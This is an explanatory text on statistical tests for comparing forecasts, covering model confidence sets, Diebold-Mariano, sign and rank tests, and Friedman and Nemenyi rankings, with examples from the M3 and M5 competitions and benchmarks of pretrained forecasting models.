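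The test also detects excessive caution more easily than excessive optimism. In a simpler experiment with constant volatility, Bauer had a forecaster report the wrong quantile of the true distribution. With 251 days, the test found the error in 14.4% of samples when the forecaster overstated risk by reporting the 0.5% quantile instead of the 1% quantile, and in 1.0% when the forecaster understated risk by reporting the 1.5% quantile. With 2,500 days, it found the error in 45.1% and 14.6% of samples.

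Bauer then built 75% model confidence sets from five models. The true model allowed for heavy tails and for volatility that rises more after losses than after gains. The other four lacked one or both of these features, and one of them also assumed constant volatility. The table covers the simulations with the heaviest tails and gives the percentage of samples in which the procedure removed each model.

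| Model | 1% value-at-risk, 251 days | 1%, 2,500 days | 10% value-at-risk, 251 days | 10%, 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 22% | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| Heavy tails, same response to gains and losses | 22% | 15% | 12% | 49% |
| Normal tails, stronger response to losses | 2% | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Normal tails, same response to gains and losses | 9% | 21% | 61% | 100% |
| Constant volatility | 59% | 99% | 84% | 100% |

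At the 1% level with a year of data, the procedure removed the true model about ten times as often as the model that differed from it only in assuming normal tails. The set still contained the true model in 78% of samples, above the nominal 75%. But a researcher who treated membership in the set as a sign of quality would have favoured models that understated risk. At the 10% level, the removals mostly followed the true ranking.

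Bauer concludes that the model confidence set is unsuitable for detecting optimistic 1% value-at-risk forecasts, and argues against using it on very short samples to choose which models to average. With four or more years of data, the set usually contained the best model far more often than its nominal level implied, so Bauer considers a significance level as high as 25% safe to use to gain power. With ten candidate models instead of five, the procedure was less likely to remove inferior ones, so adding implausible candidates weakens this procedure too. All the models had fixed parameters, and Bauer did not study the effect of estimation error.

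### Several horizons

Researchers often compare the same two models at several forecast horizons, which is another form of multiple testing. If a study tests each horizon from 1 to 12 months at the 5% level and the models are equally accurate at all of them, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 46% if the tests are independent. The tests are usually dependent, because forecasts for the next 11 and 12 months cover mostly the same events.

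*Evaluating Forecasts at Multiple Horizons*, a paper in the *Journal of Forecasting*, extends the Diebold-Mariano test to several horizons using the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far a set of averages is from zero, taking into account their variances and correlations, much as S does for several models. The method accounts for covariances between errors at different horizons and for overlapping forecasts.

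Suppose the Diebold-Mariano statistics at two horizons are both 2, with a correlation of 0.5. The squared distance is (4 + 4 − 2 × 0.5 × 4) / (1 − 0.25) = 5.33. This is below the chi-squared critical value of 5.99, so a joint test would not reject, although each separate test would. Because the two statistics are correlated, the second adds little new evidence. If they were 2 and −2, the squared distance would be 16 and the joint test would reject, because opposite results are unlikely when the statistics are positively correlated. The rejection would show that the models differ at some horizon, but not that either is better overall.

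To test whether one model is better on average across horizons, a researcher can average the loss differences over the horizons and run a single test. If the loss differences have the same variance at both horizons, two statistics of 2 combine to 2.31, which is significant, while 2 and −2 combine to zero. A third possible claim, that one model is better at *every* horizon, requires evidence at each of them.

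The joint test needs an estimate of every variance and covariance across horizons, which means 78 estimates for 12 horizons. These estimates are poor when there are few forecasts, and worse at long horizons because the forecasts overlap. The paper's simulations gave promising results with large amounts of data, which many macroeconomic studies do not have. For a short quarterly series, it is more reliable to choose one main horizon or an average across horizons in advance, or to apply Holm's correction to a few separate tests.

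## Sign and rank tests for two forecasts

The tests so far compare average losses, and most rely on approximations that improve as the number of forecasts grows. Diebold and Mariano also offered two exact tests in their 1995 paper. An exact test with a nominal level of 5% rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time in a sample of any length, even one of eight or twelve forecasts. The sign test uses only the sign of each loss difference, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the differences by absolute size. Both need independent observations, and neither has quite the same null hypothesis as the Diebold-Mariano test.

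### The sign test

The null hypothesis of the sign test is that the loss difference has a median of zero, which means that each forecast has a 50% chance of being the better one in any period. The test works as follows:

1. Drop any periods in which the two losses are equal, which leaves N.
2. Count the periods in which forecast B had the lower loss.
3. Compare the count with the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a count at least as lopsided, in either direction.

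Twelve tosses of a fair coin have 4,096 equally likely outcomes, and 79 of them contain two heads or fewer (1 with none, 12 with one and 66 with two). If B did better in 10 of 12 periods, the two-sided p-value is therefore 2 × 79/4,096 = 0.039. If B did better in 9 of 12, it is 0.146.

| Forecasts | Wins needed to reject at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 27 |
| 60 | 39 |

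Five forecasts are never enough, because even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625.

Diebold and Lopez warn that a zero median loss difference is not the same as equal median losses. If forecast A's losses in three periods are 1, 2 and 3, and forecast B's are 2, 3 and 1, both medians are 2, but the median difference (A minus B) is −1 because A's loss is lower by 1 in two of the three periods.

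When each forecast is a single number, the sign test gives the same result under squared error and absolute error, because the forecast closer to the outcome has the lower loss under both.

*Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (DelSole and Tippett, 2016) presents the sign test as a plot. The line moves up one step whenever forecast A does better and down one step whenever B does. If the forecasts are equally good and the periods are independent, the line has about a 95% chance of being within 2√N steps of zero after N forecasts, or within 20 steps after 100 forecasts. A change in the line's slope shows when the forecasts' relative performance changed.

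DelSole and Tippett applied the test to climate models that forecast sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific, where warm periods are known as El Niño. One American model began using new satellite data in October 1998, which changed its average error. After a bias correction based on the years up to 1998, every other model was significantly better than this one within a few years. When they started the plot in 1982 instead, its slope changed visibly around 2000, so a forecaster who did not know about the satellite data could still have noticed the problem.

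### The signed-rank test

A win by a wide margin counts the same as a narrow one in the sign test. The signed-rank test gives more weight to the larger differences:

1. Rank the loss differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to T for the largest.
2. Add up the ranks of the positive differences.
3. Compare the sum with its distribution when each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference.

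Under the null hypothesis, the sum has a mean of T(T + 1)/4 and a variance of T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/24. Tables give exact critical values for short samples, and the normal approximation is good for longer ones.

The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the loss differences are symmetric around zero, so a difference of +3 is as likely as one of −3. The sign test does not require symmetry, but when symmetry holds, the signed-rank test can be more powerful.

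The similarly named Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which Hewamalage and colleagues list as a way to compare two forecasts, is meant for two unrelated samples. It ranks all the losses together and ignores which ones belong to the same period. Suppose A's losses in eight periods are 1.1, 2.1 and so on up to 8.1, and B's are 1.0, 2.0 and so on up to 8.0. B does better every time, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.008. The rank-sum test gives about 0.7, because the variation between periods hides the small, consistent gap. DelSole and Tippett's earlier paper, *Comparing Forecast Skill*, found that familiar tests which ignore this pairing are biased towards finding no difference, and that the bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts. It recommends the sign and signed-rank tests among four suitable alternatives.

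### An example in which the tests disagree

Take twelve loss differences from independent one-step forecasts:

0.8, 0.3, 1.1, −0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5, 1.0, 0.7, −7.3

The ten positive values sum to 7.5 and the two negative values sum to −7.5, so the mean is zero. By absolute value, −0.2 ranks first (the smallest) and −7.3 ranks twelfth, so the negative ranks sum to 13 and the positive ranks sum to 65.

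| Test | Result | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano | Mean of 0, statistic of 0 | 1.00 |
| Sign | 10 of 12 positive | 0.039 |
| Signed-rank | Negative ranks sum to 13 | 0.042 |

These results are all correct. The Diebold-Mariano test concerns average loss, which was the same for both forecasts. The sign test concerns which forecast had the smaller loss more often, and that was B. The signed-rank test concerns whether the loss differences are symmetric around zero, and they are not, since most are small and positive and one is large and negative.

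The Diebold-Mariano statistic of zero is also weak evidence that the forecasts are equally accurate. A 95% confidence interval for the expected difference, based on the t distribution, runs from about −1.5 to 1.5. Without the last observation, the mean difference would be 0.66 and the statistic 5.69, so the conclusion depends on one period.

If the last difference were −73 instead of −7.3, the signs and ranks would stay the same, and both exact tests would still favour B. But the average loss difference would be −5.5, heavily in A's favour. The Diebold-Mariano test would not detect this either. Its statistic would be only −0.93, because one very large value raises the standard error about as much as it shifts the mean.

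### When the tests answer the same question

If the distribution of the loss differences is symmetric, its mean (if it exists) equals its median. All three tests then have the same null hypothesis, and the choice among them depends only on size and power.

Luger (2004), in *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy*, shows that the loss difference d is symmetric around zero if the two forecasts have exchangeable errors, meaning that swapping the labels A and B leaves the joint distribution of the errors unchanged. Swapping the labels turns d into −d, so d and −d must have the same distribution. The argument holds even if the errors are strongly correlated with each other or their volatility changes over time.

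Exchangeability is a much stronger condition than equal expected loss. Suppose forecast A always misses by 2, while B misses by 1 four times out of five and by 4 otherwise. Both have an expected squared error of 4, so the null hypothesis of the Diebold-Mariano test is true. But B is closer to the outcome 80% of the time, and with 20 independent forecasts the sign test rejects in about 80% of samples. These rejections are evidence that B is usually more accurate, not that it has the lower expected loss.

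Without symmetry, the signed-rank test is not a test of the median either. A post on the R statistics mailing list, *Wilcoxon signed rank test and its requirements*, explains that it then concerns the median of the pairwise means. These are the averages of every pair of loss differences, including each difference paired with itself. The twelve numbers above give 78 averages, of which 65 are positive. The number of positive averages always equals the sum of the positive ranks. The median of the averages is 0.625, while the twelve numbers themselves have a median of 0.65 and a mean of zero.

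The two medians can be much further apart. If the 14 smallest of 20 loss differences in absolute value favour B and the 6 largest favour A, the ranks on each side sum to 105. The signed-rank test then detects no difference, although B did better 70% of the time. Diebold and Lopez treat symmetry as an empirical matter that a researcher can check in the data, but such a check has little power with only a dozen forecasts.

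### Forecasts several steps ahead

Both exact tests assume that the loss differences are independent, which is usually false for overlapping forecasts. If h-step loss differences are dependent only up to lag h − 1, those h periods apart are independent. Diebold and Mariano therefore suggested dividing the series into h subseries, each containing every h-th difference, testing each at a level of 5%/h, and rejecting the null hypothesis if any of the tests rejects it. By the Bonferroni argument from the previous section, the overall size is at most 5%.

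Splitting the forecasts into subseries can greatly reduce the sign test's power. With 24 forecasts three steps ahead, the first subseries contains forecasts 1, 4, 7, ..., 22, and each of the three has eight observations and is tested at the 1.67% level. Eight wins out of eight give a p-value of 0.8%, but seven give 7%, so the test rejects only if one forecast wins every time in some subseries. If B does better 80% of the time, the chance of rejection is 17% for each subseries and about 42% overall, treating the three as independent. With 24 independent one-step forecasts, the sign test would detect the same advantage in 81% of samples.

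Diebold and Lopez mention that one could test a single subseries at the full 5% level and discard the rest of the data. Here, rejecting the null would also require eight wins out of eight, so the power would be 17%.

Splitting the series also fails if the dependence lasts longer than h − 1 periods. DelSole and Tippett tried splitting, skipping months and removing the autocorrelation with a fitted model, but forecast errors for the Pacific were still correlated after 12 months, and the conclusions depended on the method. They therefore ran the sign test on all the data and described the null hypothesis as independent tosses of a fair coin. A rejection may then mean that one forecast is better, or only that each model's good spells persist. They argue that a rejection is useful in both cases, because a forecaster can favour whichever model has been doing better.

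This is reasonable advice for combining forecasts, but the result no longer shows which forecast is better in the long run. Suppose neither is better overall, but whichever did better last month has a 75% chance of doing better again. In long samples, a nominal 5% sign test then rejects the null hypothesis about 26% of the time.

### Keeping the sizes of the losses

Luger proposed a test that is exact but does not discard the sizes of the loss differences. It uses the fact that, under symmetry, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign:

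1. Add up the loss differences.
2. Give each absolute difference a random sign and add them up again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. The p-value is the share of sums, counting the actual one, that are at least as large in absolute value as the actual sum.

For the twelve numbers the observed sum is zero, so the p-value is 1, which agrees with the Diebold-Mariano test. The null hypothesis is the same as the signed-rank test's, but the sum responds to a difference in average loss rather than in ranks.

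In Luger's simulations, with 8 to 64 forecasts and squared-error loss, the original Diebold-Mariano test at a nominal 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis in more than 20% of samples in some two-step designs. The sign-flipping test kept to the 5% level. It had almost the same power as a size-adjusted Diebold-Mariano test for one-step forecasts, and slightly less for two-step forecasts, where it has to split the sample.

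Luger also compared two sets of forecasts of three-month interest rates in Canada and the United States, one based on a theory that derives these rates from six-month rates and the other on an unrestricted regression. No test rejected equal accuracy for the United States, but some did for Canada, mainly when the estimation window was long. He takes the non-rejections as showing that forecasts from estimated models can have exchangeable errors, but they are weak evidence because each subseries had only 20 to 36 observations. Exchangeability is also unlikely when one forecast contains more estimation error than the other.

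### Arguments for and against ranks

Ranks limit the influence of any single period, which helps if an outlier is a recording error, but it is better to correct the error and use the average. If the figure is right, it belongs in the forecast's record. If a researcher still thinks a loss of 7.3 overstates how much the forecast error mattered, the loss function is wrong. Replacing it with one that grows more slowly makes that judgement explicit, whereas ranking makes the weight of each loss depend on the other losses in the sample.

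Rank tests can also have much more power than the Diebold-Mariano test when the tails are heavy. For independent, normally distributed loss differences, the sign test needs about 57% more forecasts than the Diebold-Mariano test to detect the same small shift, and the signed-rank test needs about 5% more. If the differences follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the sign test needs 38% fewer and the signed-rank test 47% fewer. Luger expected tests based only on ranks to be less powerful than his own, which uses the sizes of the differences, but this is true only when the tails are light.

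These figures assume symmetry. Without it, the extra power may come from detecting something other than a difference in average loss. When the variance is infinite, a researcher who cares about the average can instead use the subsampling method of Frederiksen and colleagues. If even the expected loss is infinite, the median still exists and a sign test is still meaningful.

The exactness of sign and rank tests in short samples is an advantage for one-step forecasts with independent, symmetric loss differences, but it matters less than it did in 1995. In Luger's simulations, the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version of the Diebold-Mariano test was close to its nominal size for uncorrelated one-step forecasts. Fixed-smoothing methods also handle autocorrelation without splitting the sample.

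The main argument against ranks is that a rare, large loss may be what matters. In the earlier example of two prediction intervals, the loss from one miss offset the narrower interval's gains on 49 days without a miss. With 5 such misses in 250 days, the average losses would be equal, but the sign test would count 245 wins for the narrower interval. Making a rival's interval slightly narrower would therefore win on almost every day, even if the new interval covered the outcomes badly. The signed-rank test gives the five misses the highest ranks, but five ranks out of 250 cannot offset the other 245.

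The frequency of wins is the right measure for some uses. A contest may award its prize to the closest forecast, or a weather service may want an early sign that a model has changed, as in the Pacific example. But Diebold and Lopez point out that users often want to know how large the difference in expected loss is, and a test that discards the sizes of the losses cannot measure that.

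## Ranking several models over many series

The tests so far compare forecasts of one series over many periods. Large studies of forecasting models often have thousands of series instead, with only one score per model for each series. For example, a retailer might have every model forecast next month's sales of 30,000 products and record one loss for each product and model.

When models are ranked over many series, each observation is a series, not a date. A significant result suggests that a model would also do better on other series of the same kind, but is weak evidence about other months. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) treats results on different data sets as independent measurements, and so considers it simpler to compare classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) over many data sets than on one. Forecasts of many series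 for the same month are seldom independent, which causes problems discussed below.

The units also differ between series, so an error of 10 may be trivial for a power grid's load in megawatts and enormous for an exchange rate. Forecasters therefore often use the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which divides a model's mean absolute error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the earlier data. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous season, such as the same weekday last week. Even scaled errors can be much larger on some series than on others, and Demšar warns that a total failure on one data set can outweigh fair results on most of the rest. Many studies avoid this by ranking the models on each series and averaging the ranks.

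### The Friedman test

The economist Milton Friedman proposed a test for this design in 1937. With m models and N series, it works as follows:

1. Rank the models on each series, giving 1 to the lowest loss. Models with equal losses share the average of their ranks.
2. Average each model's ranks over the N series to get its mean rank.
3. Subtract (m + 1)/2, the average of all the ranks, from each mean rank. Square the results and add them up.
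4. Multiply the sum by 12N / [m(m + 1)] and compare the result with the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

The null hypothesis is that all orderings of the models are equally likely on every series. Suppose three models have mean ranks of 1.55, 2.00 and 2.45 over 20 series. The squared deviations from 2 sum to 0.405, and the multiplier is 240/12 = 20, so the statistic is 8.1. This is above the 5% critical value of 5.99, so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

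With only two models, the Friedman test is equivalent to the sign test. With three or more, a rejection does not show which models differ, and Mariano and Preve's joint test has the same limitation.

### The Nemenyi test

The usual next step is the Nemenyi test, which calls two models different if their mean ranks differ by at least the critical distance:

CD = q × √[m(m + 1) / (6N)]

The expression under the square root is the variance of the gap between two mean ranks if all orderings are equally likely. The multiplier q adjusts for the number of pairs compared and comes from the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest of m normal draws. At the 5% level, q is 1.96 for two models, 2.73 for five and 3.31 for thirteen.

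| Models | 20 series | 100 series | 500 series | 3,003 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 4.08 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

In the three-model example, q is 2.34 and the critical distance is 0.74. The first and third models differ by 0.90, which is significant. The second model differs from each of the others by 0.45, which is not significant, so this test can also produce the overlapping groups seen earlier with pairwise tests.

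Over 3,003 series, one of two models needs to win on only about 52% of them for a significant result.

### Comparisons with the best in the M3 competition

In each of the M competitions, named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis, researchers forecast the same large collection of series. The third used 3,003 series and added more methods, especially neural networks, to those in the first two, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. Its organisers published their conclusions in 2000 without significance tests.

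Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, used rank-based tests to compare forecasting methods. Their technique, *multiple comparisons with the best*, places an interval around each method's mean rank, usually half a critical distance on either side. A method is significantly worse than the best method if their intervals do not overlap. Koning and colleagues also compared each method with the average of all methods.

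Koning and colleagues found that accuracy differed significantly between methods in the M3 competition and confirmed that more complex methods were not more accurate. They also found that the accuracy measures agreed with one another to a significant degree. But they judged that the competition had not proven one of its best-known conclusions, that a combination of methods is better than the methods it combines. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, noting that the M3 combination beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time.

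In *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, Armstrong (2007) replied that the reanalysis had tested the wrong hypothesis. The M3 comparison was with the *typical* component, and the combination's error was 4.7% lower. Koning and colleagues had instead tested whether the combination beat *all* its components, which matters only to someone who knows in advance which component is best. Armstrong also cited 30 earlier studies in which combining reduced the typical component's error by 12.5% on average.

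Armstrong is right about the hypothesis, and the two findings are compatible. A combination can be more accurate only slightly more than half the time and still have a lower average error if it avoids the largest misses. But the 30 studies are weaker evidence than they seem. Under absolute or squared error, an equally weighted average of forecasts can never have a higher loss than its components have on average. Combining therefore could not do worse in any study that made that comparison, and only the size of the gain is informative.

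Armstrong also argues that researchers should never report significance tests, and should instead report effect sizes, confidence intervals and replications. This goes too far, since checking whether a confidence interval excludes zero is itself a significance test. His advice to report the size of a difference is sound, especially with thousands of series, when almost any difference is significant.

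### Ranks against weighted errors in the M5 competition

In the fifth competition, held in 2020, 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart. The 42,840 series covered the sales of 30,490 product-store combinations and totals at eleven higher levels, up to the sales of all the stores together. According to the organisers' report, *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), each series received a scaled squared-error score. The final score weighted the series within each level by their sales in dollars and gave the twelve levels equal weight, so the single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 at the bottom level.

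The organisers then ranked the 50 best teams and their own best benchmark, a simple exponential smoothing method, on every series without weighting the series. The test they used, multiple comparisons with the best, gave a very different order.

| Entry | Place by weighted error | Weighted error compared with the benchmark | Place by mean rank (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YJ_STU | 1 | −22.4% | 13 |
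| Matthias | 2 | −21.3% | 48 |
| mf | 3 | −20.2% | 6 |
| SHJ | 8 | −18.5% | 1 |
| Benchmark | – | – | 42 |

Four of the five prize-winning teams were significantly worse than the best team by mean rank. The organisers say this is because the winners concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products, which counted most towards the score. The bottom level also dominates the mean ranks because it makes up 71% of all the series, and the runner-up was among the weakest of the 50 teams at that level.

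The report's summary describes the winning submissions as significantly more accurate than the benchmarks in terms of ranks. This is not true of the runner-up, which came below the benchmark.

Both orders are valid. A company that wants to reduce its forecast errors in dollar terms should prefer the weighted error, while the ranks are more useful for finding a method that does well on a typical product in a typical store.

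### Thirteen forecasters on data from 2026

Pretrained forecasting models learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without being fitted to them. Their training data may include the public series that researchers later use to test them. To rule this out, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, had each model forecast from 1 January 2026, after every model in their study had been released.

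The comparison covered thirteen forecasters. Six were pretrained models from the Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai families. Four were classical statistical methods: the seasonal naive forecast, automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and Theta, a simple method that did very well in M3. The other three were machine-learning models trained on each group of series. The seven groups came from Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, the Danish power grid and exchange rates. Each series had one starting date and one score, covering for example the next 14 days or 48 hours.

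The table shows the best mean rank in each class. Its last two columns apply the Nemenyi formula to the published mean ranks.

| Group | Series | Best pretrained | Best classical | Best trained on the group | Critical distance | Models tied with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 500 | 4.58 | 7.90 | 7.24 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 500 | 4.89 | 7.51 | 6.69 | 0.82 | 2 |
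| Wikipedia, monthly | 500 | 5.15 | 7.09 | 7.59 | 0.82 | 4 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 5.48 | 7.45 | 6.31 | 1.05 | 6 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 5.68 | 7.15 | 6.16 | 0.94 | 6 |
| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 5.70 | 5.04 | 7.13 | 2.69 | 10 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 5.93 | 6.31 | 6.72 | 3.39 | 12 |

The paper reports smaller tied sets, with two models tied with the best on daily Wikipedia views, five on weather and six on electricity. Those sets match a critical distance about √2 times too small (0.58 instead of 0.82 for 500 series). Dividing by √2 twice when calculating q would produce this error.

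With the right distance, the pretrained models still clearly beat the classical methods in five groups. They beat every other kind of model only on Wikipedia views, because N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each group, ties with the best model on weather and air quality. On electricity, Theta ranks first, but ten of the other twelve models are statistically indistinguishable from it.

For exchange rates, the Friedman statistic calculated from the mean ranks is 17.3, below the critical value of 21.0, so the thirteen models, including the seasonal naive forecast, do not differ significantly. This is plausible because economists have long found exchange rates hard to predict. A small sample would also tend to produce this result, as the mean ranks of two models would have to differ by 3.4 places out of a possible 12 for the difference to be significant. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that the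 result does not prove there is no difference.

They also found that the TimesFM models outranked the Chronos models by 0.53 places on Wikipedia views but by only 0.09 on the other series. Wikipedia views make up most of TimesFM's training data, so they conclude that testing on new dates does not remove the advantage of having trained on the same type of data. They present this as an association, and their very small p-value depends on the assumption that all 2,254 series are independent.

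### One series that moved the mean by millions

One Danish electricity series recorded hydroelectric output in an area with almost no hydroelectric plants. Every value was zero except for one reading of 0.000001. MASE divides by the seasonal naive error on the earlier data, which was therefore about one billionth. Two neural networks forecast a small positive amount instead of zero and had MASE values of about 400 million and 60 million on this series.

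The group then had 47 series, so this one raised the two models' mean scores to about 8.5 million and 1.3 million. The conclusion from the ranks was the same with or without it, since one series out of 47 can change a mean rank by at most 12/47, or about 0.26. Moghadasi and Ghaderi later excluded the series under a general rule for near-constant data.

The example is good evidence for using ranks when the scaling causes an extreme score. The two networks' forecasts were almost perfect and looked terrible only because of the denominator. The example does not show that ranks are better when the extreme losses are real, as with the missed prediction intervals in earlier sections.

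### The result depends on which models take part

The mean ranks of two models depend on every other model in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016) argue in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* that researchers should therefore stop using the Nemenyi test and similar tests.

Suppose model A beats model B on 13 of 20 series. If they are the only two models, their mean ranks are 1.35 and 1.65, and the difference is not significant because the gap of 0.30 is below the critical distance of 0.44. Now suppose the comparison also includes three models that rank between A and B whenever A wins, and behind both whenever B wins.

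| | Series | A, two models | B, two models | A, five models | B, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank when A wins | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rank when B wins | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 20 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 3.60 |

The gap in average rank between A and B is now 2.25 and the critical distance is 1.36, so the difference is significant, although their forecast losses have not changed. The gap grew because each win for A now puts it four places ahead of B, while each win for B still puts it one place ahead of A.

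This can easily happen by accident. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a researcher who proposes a new model often includes several weaker versions of it. When the new model does well, the weaker versions tend to do well too, which lowers the rival's rank.

Adding more series does not solve the problem. If A and B were equally likely to win on any series, the expected gap with the three extra models would still be (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 places. The critical distance shrinks as the number of series grows, so with enough series the test would always find a difference between two models that win equally often.

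Adding models to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, model B was better than model A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other models were far better than both. Over 20 data sets, the sign test detected the difference between A and B in 94% of samples, and the mean-rank test in 4.6%, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. A and B always took the last two places, so their ranks could differ by only one on each data set. The mean-rank test's formula allows for gaps of up to four, which makes the variance five times too large. The result was therefore significant only when B beat A on all 20 data sets.

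They found the same instability in real results for seven classifiers on 54 data sets. When two of the classifiers were compared alongside two of the other five, the difference between the first two was significant for seven of the ten possible choices of the others. A signed-rank test between the two gives a p-value of 0.0002 whichever others are included. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (Ismail Fawaz, 2024) gives a similar example from time series classification, in which replacing one model with another reversed the order of two others and made the difference between them significant.

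Mean ranks are still a reasonable way to order a fixed set of competitors. In M5, no single researcher chose the entrants, so nobody could easily have picked them to favour one team. But the objection rules out using the gap between two mean ranks as evidence about those two models alone.

### Series that share the same shocks

The critical distance assumes that the series are independent. The M5 organisers describe their series as aligned and highly correlated, and many of them are sums of others. A public holiday or a storm affects thousands of products at once, and a model that handles it well gains on all of them. The 29 exchange rates in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study are all against the euro, so a sudden move in the euro changes all of them.

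Even weak dependence between series matters when there are many of them. Suppose two equally good models are ranked on 500 series, and the gap between their ranks has a correlation of 0.02 between any two series. The variance of the average gap is then 1 + 499 × 0.02 ≈ 11 times the value the formula gives, so the 500 series contain as much information as about 46 independent ones. A nominal 5% test of the two models would reject equal accuracy in about 55% of samples.

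Adding more series from the same period hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.02, any number of series gives no more information than 50 independent ones. Forecasting from several starting dates works better. If there are enough dates, the researcher can average the scaled loss differences over all the series at each date and run the Diebold-Mariano test on the resulting series of averages. A shock that affects every product then counts as one event. With a single starting date, as in M5 and the thirteen-forecaster study, the p-values cannot show whether the same models would do best in another month.

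### Ranks ignore the size of the gain

Like the sign test, a mean rank counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so it cannot show whether changing models is worthwhile. In the thirteen-forecaster study, the best pretrained model's mean scaled error was 28% lower than the best classical method's on weekly Wikipedia views and 12.5% lower on weather. Both differences are significant, but the corresponding gaps in mean rank, 2.62 and 1.97, are proportionally closer.

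The best argument for ranks here is that the average loss may be meaningless, as with the Danish series, or may reflect only the few series that are hardest to forecast. Reporting the size of the gain next to the rank answers the objection to ranks more directly than choosing between ranks and average loss.

### Whether the Nemenyi test is too cautious

Another common criticism is that the Nemenyi test misses real differences. With thirteen models, it uses the same critical value q, 3.31, for all 78 pairs. Holm's correction starts slightly higher, at about 3.41, but its critical value falls with each rejection and reaches about 2.99 when 18 pairs remain. A researcher who only wants to compare twelve models with a benchmark chosen in advance needs twelve tests, with a Bonferroni critical value of 2.87.

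Multiple comparisons with the best usually still use the larger q, although the reader compares the other models only with the best one. Some of this caution is justified, because the same data also determine which model is best.

The loss of power matters for the 29 exchange rates but hardly at all for M5, where the critical distance for 51 entries was only about 0.4 and the mean ranks ran from roughly 22 to 30. Dependence between series has the opposite effect, so with thousands of correlated series the test is more likely to give a false positive than to fail to detect a real difference.

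### Pairwise tests instead of mean ranks

Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the Nemenyi test with a sign test or a signed-rank test for each pair, adjusted for the number of pairs. In the example above, A's 13 wins out of 20 give a sign-test p-value of 0.26, regardless of which other models are compared.

The signed-rank test is usually more powerful, but using it across many series requires losses on a common scale, such as MASE. It also assumes that the differences in loss are distributed symmetrically, which is doubtful when one model occasionally fails badly.

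Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ran signed-rank tests, comparing each model with the winner in its group and applying Holm's correction. As in the Canadian inflation study described earlier, the drawback is that the winner came first partly by luck. Testing all 78 pairs avoids this problem but requires a stricter significance threshold.

Ismail Fawaz shows that, even with Holm's correction, whether two models differ significantly can depend on which other models are in the comparison. A p-value of 0.015 is significant if it comes from the only test in a study, but not if it is the smallest of ten. The unadjusted p-value and the direction of the difference stay the same. Readers can apply their own correction if a paper reports both.

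### Win rates and skill scores

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares models on 100 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy, retail and health, and avoids mean ranks. A task is a data set with a horizon and an accuracy measure, and may contain one series or thousands. Each model gets one average loss per task.

The benchmark reports two numbers for each model. The *average win rate* is the probability that the model has a lower loss than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half a win. The *skill score* measures how much the model reduces the error of a seasonal naive forecast:

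1. Divide the model's error on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's error.
2. Limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100.
3. Take the geometric mean of the ratios and subtract it from 1.

Reciprocal error ratios cancel out in a geometric mean. If a model halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another, its skill score is zero. The arithmetic mean of the ratios 0.5 and 2 would be 1.25, as if the model were 25% worse than the baseline.

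Capping the ratios limits the effect of failures like the one on the Danish series. Across 47 tasks, a single ratio at the cap of 100 raises the geometric mean by only about 10%.

The win rate contains the same information as the mean rank, as Shchur and colleagues prove. On one task with M models, a model in place r has r − 1 rivals ahead of it and beats the rest of its M − 1 rivals. The share it beats is 1 − (r − 1)/(M − 1). A tie gives half a win and half a place, so the formula still holds. Averaging over the tasks gives

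win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (M − 1)

A lower mean rank therefore always means a higher win rate. Shchur and colleagues also show that Elo ratings, the system used in chess, put the models in the same order if every model attempts every task.

Average win rates therefore have the weakness that Benavoli and colleagues criticise. In the example above, A's win rate is 65% and B's is 35% when only those two models are compared. Adding the three extra models raises A's to 91% and leaves B's at 35%. Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that win rates change when models are added and do not reflect the size of the gains, so they also publish skill scores, along with a *pairwise* win rate for each pair of models. A's pairwise win rate against B is 65% with or without the extra models.

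The table shows some of the 21 models under the benchmark's main measure, a version of MASE for probabilistic forecasts.

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
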